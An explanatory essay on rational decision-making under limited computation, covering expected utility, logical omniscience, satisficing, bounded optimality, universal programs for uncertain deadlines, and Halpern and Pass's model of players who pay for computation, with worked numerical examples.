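# Rational and optimal behavior under a limited computational budget

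## Why does rationality need a computational budget?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose among actions whose results are uncertain. Classical decision theory ranks actions by how good their possible results are and how likely, and ignores the computation needed to find the top-ranked action. For real agents, that computation always uses part of a computational budget, which is the time, memory or random bits they may use before they must act. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of rational behavior that account for this budget, and the definitions sometimes disagree.

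The classical rule is to maximize expected utility. Suppose an action can lead to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The action's expected utility is

V = p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and a rational agent picks an action with the largest V. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5, which beats doing nothing. The rule has a respectable foundation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from conditions on preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives in a compact form. Roughly, the agent can rank any two gambles without going in circles, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others leaves their order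 alone. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing V.

The conditions ignore the computation needed to use the formula. An agent needs probabilities, and the laws of probability require it to assign 1 to whatever follows logically from what it already knows and 0 to whatever contradicts it. The agent must therefore already know every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. This assumption is harmless in many models but makes others useless. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives an example from computer security, where the aim is to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker would know the factors immediately, because they follow logically from the number.

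### A bet on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two options. One pays 0.6 for certain. The other pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The 0.6 seems the sensible choice, because nobody knows the digit and the binary digits of pi look like coin flips, so the bet seems worth about 0.5.

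Classical theory cannot reproduce this reasoning. The digit is a mathematical fact, so its probability of being 1 is either 1 or 0, not one half. Under the theory, the only option is to compute the digit, then take the bet if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is not. If the work grows in proportion to the digit's position, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A shortcut might exist, since Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The case for taking the 0.6 therefore rests on a conjecture about what feasible programs can predict, and classical theory has no place for that kind of reason.

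In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, pointed out that his theory requires anyone who must bet on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

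The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, none of which fully settles the bet. The statistician I. J. Good proposed replacing the mathematical fact with an accomplice who knows it and withholds it, so that the agent is uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This makes even odds defensible, but only by changing what they are about. Other statisticians kept omniscience as the ideal and measured how far a real agent falls short of it, which does not tell the agent how to reason well within its limits. Bruno de Finetti would have admitted only events that some finite procedure can verify, but the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi passes that test because a finite procedure for computing it exists, even though it would take far too long to carry out.

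The problem also arises outside examples about pi. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies an agent with a fixed, small decision problem who receives a signal and has a complete description of the process that generated it. Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time procedure picks the exactly optimal action for every such process and signal, unless one action is best in every possible state of the world. A polynomial-time procedure is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The proof encodes in the signal the question of whether a given logical circuit outputs "yes" on more than half of its possible inputs. The answer determines which of two actions the agent's beliefs favor, so a procedure that always chose correctly would also answer the question about the circuit, which the conjecture implies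 no polynomial-time procedure can do in general. The argument needs only two possible signals. Accepting a nearly optimal choice does not help either, if the guarantee has to hold after every signal and has to beat what the agent could get by ignoring signals.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient procedure that works for every signal-generating process, but many ordinary decisions may still be easy. Liu also shows that random sampling works well when the number of possible signals is modest and the agent can tolerate occasional failures.

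### Simon's economic man

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that traditional theory assumes "economic man" has "a skill in computation" that lets him find the best option open to him. Simon proposed treating limits on computing capacity like an animal's top speed, as constraints that belong in the definition of rational choice even though they are internal to the chooser. He later called this approach bounded rationality.

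Simon's best-known substitute for maximizing is satisficing. The agent sets a threshold, called the aspiration level, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. The agent lowers the threshold if good offers are scarce and raises it if they come easily. Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon studied two middle-game chess positions in which eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

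Satisficing still requires a way to set the threshold. Simon worked out the optimal acceptance price for the house in an appendix, and observed that the seller would need almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers to calculate it. Satisficing was supposed to remove that kind of requirement. It describes much of human behavior, but it does not by itself determine which of two satisficers is more rational.

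### Cap it, price it, or restrict its growth

Later work brings computation into the definition in three main ways.

The most direct way to set a computational budget is to fix a machine and a limit on time or memory, then compare only the programs that can run within that limit. If the limit in the pi bet is 10¹⁸ steps, the agent can't compute the digit and must do something else. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a standard of rationality this way, called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine scores better in a given set of environments. The paper's motivating example is chess under tournament rules, where a program that searches every game to its end would run out of time and lose long before it found the best move.

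When optimality is defined relative to a cap on computation, the same program may be optimal on one machine and poor on a faster one. The definition also gives no useful guidance about a single isolated question. Either "print 0" or "print 1" immediately returns the correct 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, and that program is the best one for the question under any cap, but nobody can say which it is. The definition becomes useful only when a program has to handle many problems. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise hold that no theory could determine the best way to spend, for instance, ten hours on a particular computer on any given problem. They ask only that an agent learn to choose well over a long series of decisions.

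Alternatively, the theorist can subtract some utility for each step of computation and have the agent maximize what remains. In 1971 Good called this "type II" rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In the pi bet, an agent that gives itself an even chance of winning gets 0.6 by taking the safe option. If it could learn the digit first, it would get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 0.2, so computing it in 10¹⁰⁰ steps is worthwhile only if each step subtracts less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹.

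This calculation began from even odds on a mathematical fact, which logical omniscience forbids, and accounting for the resources used in computation does not provide those odds. Deciding how long to think also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. Simon objected more bluntly that a real organism does not, in general, know how much effort its search will take.

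Computer scientists usually limit how fast the number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem, rather than the number itself. They allow every program whose growth falls in a certain class, usually polynomial time. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which is polynomial. The fastest factoring method described in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. Finding the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi isn't polynomial either, at least by the obvious method. The position 10¹⁰⁰ can be written in only 333 binary digits, so a method that needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps is exponential in the length of the question.

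Polynomial time is an attractive definition of efficiency because it hardly depends on the details of the machine (quantum computers may be an exception) or on how the input is encoded, and because an efficient program that calls another efficient program remains efficient. But it doesn't specify how long a program takes at any particular input size. Aaronson concedes that a program taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one taking 1.00000001ⁿ does not, yet the second is faster until n reaches about thirty trillion. The field accepts this because the two labels match practice often enough. A growth class also doesn't apply to a single bet of fixed size, so to bring the pi bet under it, one has to imagine an endless series of bets on ever more remote digits.

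When a budget is defined by a growth class, such as polynomial time, there may be no best program. Suppose a player earns 1 for finding an n-bit secret string protected by encryption that no efficient program can break. The player can still guess, and each new guess adds about 2⁻ⁿ to the chance of success. Any program the player uses can therefore be improved slightly by adding one more guess. The usual fix is to ignore negligible differences, meaning those that shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. A polynomial number of extra guesses still adds only a negligible gain, so all polynomial-time guessing programs count as tied. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) adopts this fix from earlier work.

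### Matching pennies

Budgets matter more when the uncertainty comes from another agent, who may be an opponent, than when it comes from the secret string. The simplest example is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if their choices match and loses 1 to the second otherwise.

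Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p, but not the outcome of each toss, can reduce the first player's average payoff to −|2p − 1|. At p = 0.6, the opponent does this by always showing tails, and wins an average of 0.2 a round. At p = 0.5, the average is 0 whatever the opponent does, and no other p guarantees as much. The value of a zero-sum game is the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent when allowed to randomize, which is 0 here. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its expected payoff falls below the value against an opponent who responds optimally. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.6, and 1 for a player who always shows heads.

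If the first player can't randomize, or the opponent can foresee each toss, the first player can do no better than follow what Simon calls the max-min rule, which is to assume the worst will follow from each choice and take the choice whose worst result is least bad. This guarantees the pure maximin payoff. In matching pennies that payoff is −1, because an opponent who foresees the choice can beat either heads or tails. An unpredictable player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0, so unpredictability is worth 1 per round.

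A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use fair coins. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is an approximate version, no player can gain more than ε by switching. Suppose the first player uses the 0.6 coin and the second uses a fair one. The second could gain 0.2 by always showing tails and the first could gain nothing, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.2.

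This assumes the player has a fair coin, but random bits are also part of the budget. A player without a coin could instead run a program that chooses heads or tails from successive binary digits of pi. If the opponent has too little computing power to compute the digits in time, and no shortcut exists, this should work about as well as a coin. But an opponent who knows the program and has a faster machine can run it in advance and win every round. The player's payoff then falls from about 0 to −1, even though its program may be the best its machine can run in both cases.

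An agent's opponents may have more computation than it does, and so may an overseer who checks its work or a successor that takes over its task. Competitors can also keep buying more, in what Halpern and colleagues call a "computational arms race". If "optimal" is relative to a budget, in what sense is the agent's behavior still optimal when another party has a larger one?

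## What is the best program for a given machine?

Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality because they were unhappy with artificial intelligence research in the early 1990s, when theorists studied agents that nobody could build and engineers built working systems by trial and error. They looked for a property that a real machine can have and its designer would want, and they compared four candidates.

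At every instant, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed so far. Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Calculative rationality is much easier to achieve but often useless. For example, a calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent (roughly Good's type II idea) finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, but finding that combination also takes time. A bounded optimal agent behaves as well as its computational resources allow.

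### From actions to programs

Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality are standards for individual decisions or the deliberation behind them, while bounded optimality is a standard for the program. Russell and Subramanian evaluate the program because a designer controls an agent's decisions only through its code, and a standard for decisions can be impossible for any program to meet.

To make this exact, they divide time into steps and describe behavior by an agent function. For every possible history of observations, this function lists what the agent does next, which may be nothing if it is still thinking. A machine M runs a program l one step at a time. At each step it takes in the current observation and the program's internal state, executes as many instructions as fit, and produces an action and a new internal state. Running l on M therefore produces one particular agent function.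 The feasible functions are the ones that some program can produce in this way:

Feasible(M) = { f : f is the agent function of some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if some program gives it on time. In tournament chess, "always play the best move before the clock runs out" describes a valid agent function, but no program on an ordinary personal computer can produce it. A program that searches every game to its end has a different agent function, because it runs out of time before it chooses a move.

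The designer supplies a utility function U, which scores whole histories of the environment, and a probability p(E) for each environment E that the agent might face. The value of a program is its average score:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(history produced by l on M in E)

A perfectly rational agent would have the agent function with the highest value among all functions, feasible or not. A bounded optimal agent runs the program

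l* = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run

where "argmax" means the program at which V is largest.

A finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, so l* always exists. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power 2²⁶ candidates, and at least one of them scores highest. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said he had been looking for a definition of intelligence "that would necessarily have a solution". He accepted a consequence many people will find odd, that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". One can only ask which configuration would do best on average across the problems the system will meet.

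Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that people may need to judge the quality of an AI agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made the decision. Bounded optimality doesn't provide a way to make that judgment. The best chess program for a small computer will blunder in some positions, because the code that would prevent those blunders would use up time it needs in more common positions. No one can tell from a single blunder whether the program is the best one or a poor one.

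### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian show how to find l* for a very simple kind of machine. A program for this machine is a list of decision rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected payoff of the action it recommends. The machine runs the rules in order until the list ends or a signal marks the deadline, then takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed. The environment then resets and an unrelated problem arrives.

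If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. Lists of several rules become useful when the deadline is uncertain.

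Their example has three rules:

- a quick rule with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds
- a medium rule with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds
- a slow rule with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Suppose the program runs all three rules in order. The quick rule finishes at 2 seconds, the medium rule at 7 and the slow rule at 14. If the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds, the program has nothing to offer and scores 0. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the program scores 0.2, and with probability 0.3 it falls between 7 and 10 seconds and the program scores 0.5. The slow rule never finishes. The total is

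V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

A program that runs only the medium rule finishes at 5 seconds, beats the deadline half the time, and also scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow rule alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the quick rule alone scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and no other list of these rules beats 0.25. So the best program need not be unique. Running the quick rule before the medium one adds 0.1 to the score by giving the agent something to fall back on if the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds, but it also delays the medium rule by 2 seconds, which lowers the score by 0.1.

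The tie depends on the deadline distribution, which raises an objection to the definition of bounded optimality itself. The program l* is best only for the environments the designer had in mind. If the deadlines fall between 0 and 6 seconds, the medium rule alone scores 0.08, while the three-rule list scores 0.13, the highest score any list can achieve. If they fall between 0 and 20 seconds, the medium rule scores 0.38, the list scores 0.44 and the best possible score is 0.46. The two programs are equally good under the designer's assumption, and the definition does not favor the list even though it is much safer if that assumption is wrong. A designer who is unsure about the deadlines has to express that uncertainty in p(E) beforehand.

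### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail-sorting machine. A camera reads the postal code on each letter, and the sorter must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A correct bin scores 1 and a wrong bin scores 0. The sorter can also send the letter to a reject bin immediately, for a score between 0 and 1. The rules are 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The simulation assumes that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), so accuracy rises with running time, but each extra second adds less.

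A real sorter of the time used one network on a chip. The simulation compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which picked the network that would finish before the next letter in 50% or in 90% of cases. Both the best sequence and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher than the single network on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network had usually produced some answer before a longer one finished. Its lead over the best single network also grew as arrival times became less predictable, while its performance hardly changed.

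The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured, so it is weak evidence about real mail. The sequence's steadiness generalizes more easily, because a program that keeps a quick answer as a fallback loses less when the environment behaves unexpectedly, much as the three-rule list above does.

### Who looks for the program?

Finding the best list is manageable in this setting. Some optimal list always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2ⁿ lists to consider for n rules. A table-filling method finds the best one in about n²L steps, where L is the total running time of all the rules. No comparable method is known for richer programs, so the best one may exist but never be found. Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program for the eight-megabyte computer. They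 also concede that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal once the space of programs grows.

Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the original problem from the agent to its designer, who has to work out the best program instead of the best action. That is usually harder. The designer may also run into paradoxes that the agent was supposed to escape, for instance when an option's payoff depends on a prediction of the choice. Oesterheld and colleagues can construct their own learning agents in general, but they guarantee sensible behavior only in the limit.

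Russell and Subramanian also use learning, but they place it outside the agent. Suppose a learning algorithm studies past episodes and produces, for each running time, a rule whose quality is within ε of the best possible rule with that running time, and estimates each rule's quality to within δ. If the designer then assembles the list with the highest estimated value, its true value is, with high probability, at most ε + 2δ below that of l*. The estimation error counts twice because the estimate may be too low for the best list and too high for the chosen one. For some classes of rules, the number of episodes required grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

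The theorem shows that a designer can approach l* without knowing the rules' qualities in advance. It doesn't count the learner's computation, and it assumes that future episodes resemble past ones. Russell and Subramanian recognize that an agent that learns while it works might have no stable best program if its machine is too small, and would then have to keep rewriting itself.

Moving the work to the designer can still be worthwhile, because the designer does it once and the agent benefits every time it runs. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the work a system needs to perform a task from the work needed to produce a system that can perform it. One example is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbor and 0 otherwise. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But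 when the number of steps is a power of two, the answer depends on only two cells of the starting row, so a program can scan along 1,025 cells and compare the ends. This shortcut takes only a few lines of code and saves almost all the work, but someone first has to discover it and prove that it is correct.

Sunehag also describes a mechanical way to look for shortcuts. Given a finite set of tasks whose answers a program can check, it tries every routine up to a certain length on all of them and keeps the one that needs the least total work. A slow exhaustive method runs alongside each routine as a fallback, so the search always finishes and its result is never worse than the fallback on those tasks. This guarantee doesn't extend to other tasks. A shortcut may also save little work, because the total includes checking the answers. If the only way to check an answer about the row of cells is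 to simulate it, every candidate still needs hundreds of thousands of updates.

Companies that buy AI agents face a simpler form of the designer's problem. They choose among a few dozen ready-made programs, with one budget for testing them and another for running the one they choose. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studies this choice using records of 34 runs of AI coding agents on the same 48 software-repair tasks. The most accurate run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16 solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points, but after correction for the many comparisons, the data did not establish that the more expensive agent was better. With 48 tasks, a gap of fewer than six tasks can never pass the paper's statistical test, even before that correction. Across seven benchmarks, the data were similarly inconclusive for 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to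 the next more expensive and more accurate one.

So even with a short list of candidates, a test of realistic size may not identify l*. Finding a good candidate takes less testing. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated successive halving, which spends the same amount on every candidate, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. Their target was to pick, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. On the software tasks, successive halving reached this target at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. That figure assumes the tester knows each task's cost before running it. The advantage over other methods shrinks without that knowledge, or if the tester wants the exact best agent.

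An agent might take over part of the designer's job by tracking its own budget. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five frontier models on this in four environments, scoring the interval estimates they gave as they worked. The models tended to be too optimistic and to recognize failure late, and models that did the tasks well did not necessarily estimate well. For now, someone outside the agent still has to decide when it should stop.

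### A program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian suspected that strict bounded optimality was too demanding to support many general results, and they took a remedy from the theory of algorithms. Computer scientists consider it a real advance when a sorting method needs about n log n steps instead of n², and they ignore a trick that merely doubles the speed of each step. Asymptotic bounded optimality has the same tolerance. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that

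V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's worst score in environments of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. The program would do at least as well as any other program if its machine were k times faster than the other's. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program k times longer because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, and these programs control their own computation time.

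With this tolerance, a single program can handle every deadline. It runs the best program for a known deadline of 1 time unit, then the best programs for deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the unit is shorter than any rule's running time. Russell and Subramanian call this a universal program. With the three rules above and a unit of 1 second, no rule finishes within 1 second, the quick rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the quick rule twice and then the slow rule.

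On a machine four times faster, a universal program does at least as well as a rival built for the true deadline. Suppose the rival acts after t seconds. One of the universal program's doubling deadlines is at least t and less than 2t. The universal program finishes the part built for that deadline, along with all the shorter parts before it, in less than 4t seconds on the original machine. On the faster machine this takes less than t seconds, so it has an answer at least as good before the rival acts. If the parts are only asymptotically bounded optimal, the factor is 4 times the largest of their constants.

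When the deadline is unknown, no schedule for one problem on one processor can do better than the factor of 4. Later work studies this limit using contract algorithms, which must be told at the start how long they may run. The standard measure of a schedule is its acceleration ratio, the elapsed time divided by the length of the longest completed run, at the worst moment of interruption. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the worst moment comes just before 15 seconds have passed, when the 8-second run is almost done and the longest completed run took 4 seconds. The ratio there is 15/4, and it approaches 4 as the runs grow. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) credits Russell and Zilberstein with the doubling schedule and Zilberstein and colleagues with the proof that it is optimal in this setting. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024)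 describes the factor of 4 as the loss from running the algorithm repeatedly. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve this factor under very mild assumptions.

The universal program is Russell and Subramanian's best reply to the worry about assumed environments, and it worked as the theory predicts in the mail-sorting simulation. On a machine four times faster, it had higher throughput and accuracy than the program tailored to each arrival rate. But it addresses only uncertainty about time, so the designer still needs to know how good the rules are. When delay steadily reduces the value of a result and there is no deadline signal, the universal program also needs a target quality at which to stop. Russell and Subramanian call this target an aspiration level, after Simon. They calculate it from the performance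 of the tailored program, so the designer must already know how well that program would do.

Evaluators of AI agents have a related difficulty, because they do not know what budget a future user will have. They can impose one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, stops an agent on each level after five times as many actions as the median human needs, because a full run of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Its leaderboard also plots agents' action efficiency against the cost of each run. Sunehag compares systems over the whole range of budgets, while giving each the same amount of outside help, since a good hint can replace much work. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can reach, without needing more work than the other does. Often neither dominates, because one does better on a small budget and the other on a large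 one, so which is better depends on the budget.

### When the rival has the faster machine

The constant k is harmless to a designer who can buy a faster computer, but it matters much more in a competition, because the rival can buy one too. The scores below are for the three rules on the original machine and on faster ones, with the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Program | Original machine | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
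|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule alone | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Medium rule alone | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Slow rule alone | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Quick, medium, slow in order | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The theorem about universal programs compares 0.55 in the last column with 0.25 in the first. If both sides have the original machine, the universal program scores 0.16 and its rival scores 0.25, because the universal program would need 11 seconds to finish the slow rule and the deadline always comes sooner. If only the rival has the fast machine, the scores are 0.16 and 0.58. All of these results are compatible with asymptotic bounded optimality, which guarantees that a program is, in Russell and Subramanian's phrase, "basically along the right lines". That guarantee is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't protect a program against a better-equipped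 opponent.

How much a fourfold speedup helps depends on the task. Sunehag analyzes a procedure that searches for one correct string of n bits by testing every possibility. Each bit revealed in advance halves the search, so a machine four times faster helps only as much as revealing two bits. If n is 100, neither the agent nor a rival four times faster has a realistic chance of finding the string. The mail sorter is at the other extreme, because useful networks finish within seconds and a faster machine can sort letters that would otherwise be rejected.

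Strict bounded optimality has no constant, but its guarantee is also relative to the machine. No other program for M would score better in the same environments, which include any opponent. Russell and Subramanian's basic model has no random bits, so every program for M loses every round of matching pennies against an opponent fast enough to run the agent's program in advance. All of these programs tie for the highest value, so they are all bounded optimal.

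## What changes when thinking has a price?

A bounded optimal program gains nothing by leaving part of its allotted time unused, because computation within the limit doesn't reduce its utility. Under Good's type II rationality, each step of computation subtracts from the agent's utility, so the agent may have reason to stop thinking long before it has to, and it must also work out when to stop.

### The value of another step

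In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own expected benefit and cost. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a one-step version of their test:

value of the next step = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t steps of deliberation, V is the expected utility of the action it would choose in that state, E averages over what the next step might reveal, and κ is the utility the agent gives up to take the step. The agent should continue as long as the result is positive. It decides before seeing what the step reveals, so a step can be worth taking and still turn out to be useless.

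Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, analyze a game that illustrates the test. An agent guesses a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and earns 1 if it is correct. It can first read a series of imperfect signals about the bit, but reading each one takes effort. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, the effort of reading it reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02, and the agent decides in advance how many to read.

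| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

The agent does best to use five signals and ignore the rest, because two more would raise the chance of a correct guess by 0.037 but add 0.04 to the charge. Halpern and Pass use this game to explain why people tend to give early evidence too much weight and eventually ignore new evidence.

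The one-step test gives the wrong answer in this game. A second signal adds nothing by itself, because it either agrees with the first and leaves the guess unchanged, or disagrees and leaves the agent with even odds. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops after one signal and scores 0.680. To find the better plan, an agent has to evaluate several steps together, which takes more computation.

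Counting computation also gives value to some information that classical theory treats as worthless. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, so the classical calculation gives those digits a value of zero. But if the agent has time for only 2²⁰ attempts (about a million), its expected winnings are about 95 cents without the digits, and with them it is certain to open the safe. A cost function can impose a cap like this one by making the first 2²⁰ steps free and any further steps prohibitively expensive.

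### Deciding how long to decide

The table above took some work to calculate, and that work would also lower a type II agent's score. Suppose an agent would otherwise read one signal, and working out that five are best lowers its score by 0.06. Reading five signals instead of one raises its score by only 0.057, so it would have done better not to investigate. But it could find that out only through another calculation, which would lower its score further.

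If an agent includes the effort of solving a problem in the problem itself, it gets a new problem, which is usually harder and also takes effort to solve. Economists call this the regress problem, and John Conlisk discussed it in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality. Barton Lipman had already offered a formal reply in 1991. He modeled an agent that is unsure how to decide, how to decide how to decide, and so on, and gave conditions under which this hierarchy converges to a limit. At that limit, one can describe the agent as choosing optimally given its own limited view of the problem. This shows that the idea of such an agent can be consistent, but it doesn't give a real agent a way to reach the limit with the computation it has.

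A more practical reply is to spread the effort of computing over many decisions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes this as amortization: an agent can learn a computation it needs often, so that most of the work happens during learning. If the agent expects to play the signal game a thousand times, the 0.06 comes to 0.00006 per game, and the computation is clearly worth doing. Amortization doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once, where the agent has to follow some rule of thumb without first checking that the rule is worth following.

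### Players who choose machines

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, extend pricing from single agents to games. Each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, instead of choosing an action directly. The machine reads the player's private information, may use random bits, and outputs an action. A complexity function gives a number to each machine running on each input. That number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the trouble of switching away from a familiar strategy. Player i's utility has the form

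uᵢ(t, a, c)

where t lists every player's private information, a lists their actions and c lists the complexities of all their machines. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another machine. Because c covers everyone, the framework can describe a player who cares only about being faster than an opponent.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein had already penalized players for complexity in 1986, but his penalty depended only on the size of the machine. Halpern and Pass let the penalty depend on the input too, since the same machine can be quick on one input and very slow on another.

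One example is a game in which a single player sees a random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. In one version where computation has a price, the number has about 100 binary digits, stating an answer without checking is free, and running any program that tests the number costs $2. Testing now earns $0, so declining is better. Guessing is much worse than either, because about 3% of odd numbers of that size are prime and a player who always says "composite" loses about $27 on average.

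The point at which a player should give up depends on the price of computation. Suppose a reliable test takes n³ steps on an n-digit number, and each step costs a billionth of a dollar. If the test earns $1 more than declining, before computing costs, it is worth running on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. If computation becomes eight times cheaper, the limit rises to 2,000 digits.

The player also has options between a full test and giving up. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, mention "quick-and-dirty" programs that decline if they don't find an answer soon. A program could check only whether the number is divisible by 3, as a third of odd numbers are, then say "composite" if it is and decline if it isn't. This earns about $1.33 on average and takes almost no computation. Beyond about 2,900 digits, primes are so rare that saying "composite"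 without any test is better than declining. So the advice to give up on long numbers holds only if the sole alternative is a full test.

The player needs beliefs about mathematical facts, such as whether a program's answer is correct or how long the program will run. Halpern and Pass therefore allow mathematically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a prime number is composite or a slow program is fast. The player can then assign some probability to these states, as the bet on a digit of pi required. The framework doesn't determine what that probability should be.

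The regress also remains. In a shorter 2011 article, also called *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model does not charge players for choosing a machine, estimating its running time or thinking of alternatives. They could add these charges, but it would then be unclear what is optimal for a player who has not yet worked out its own probabilities and utilities. They consider the model appropriate for players with enough experience to know how the available machines behave.

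### Cooperation when counting is expensive

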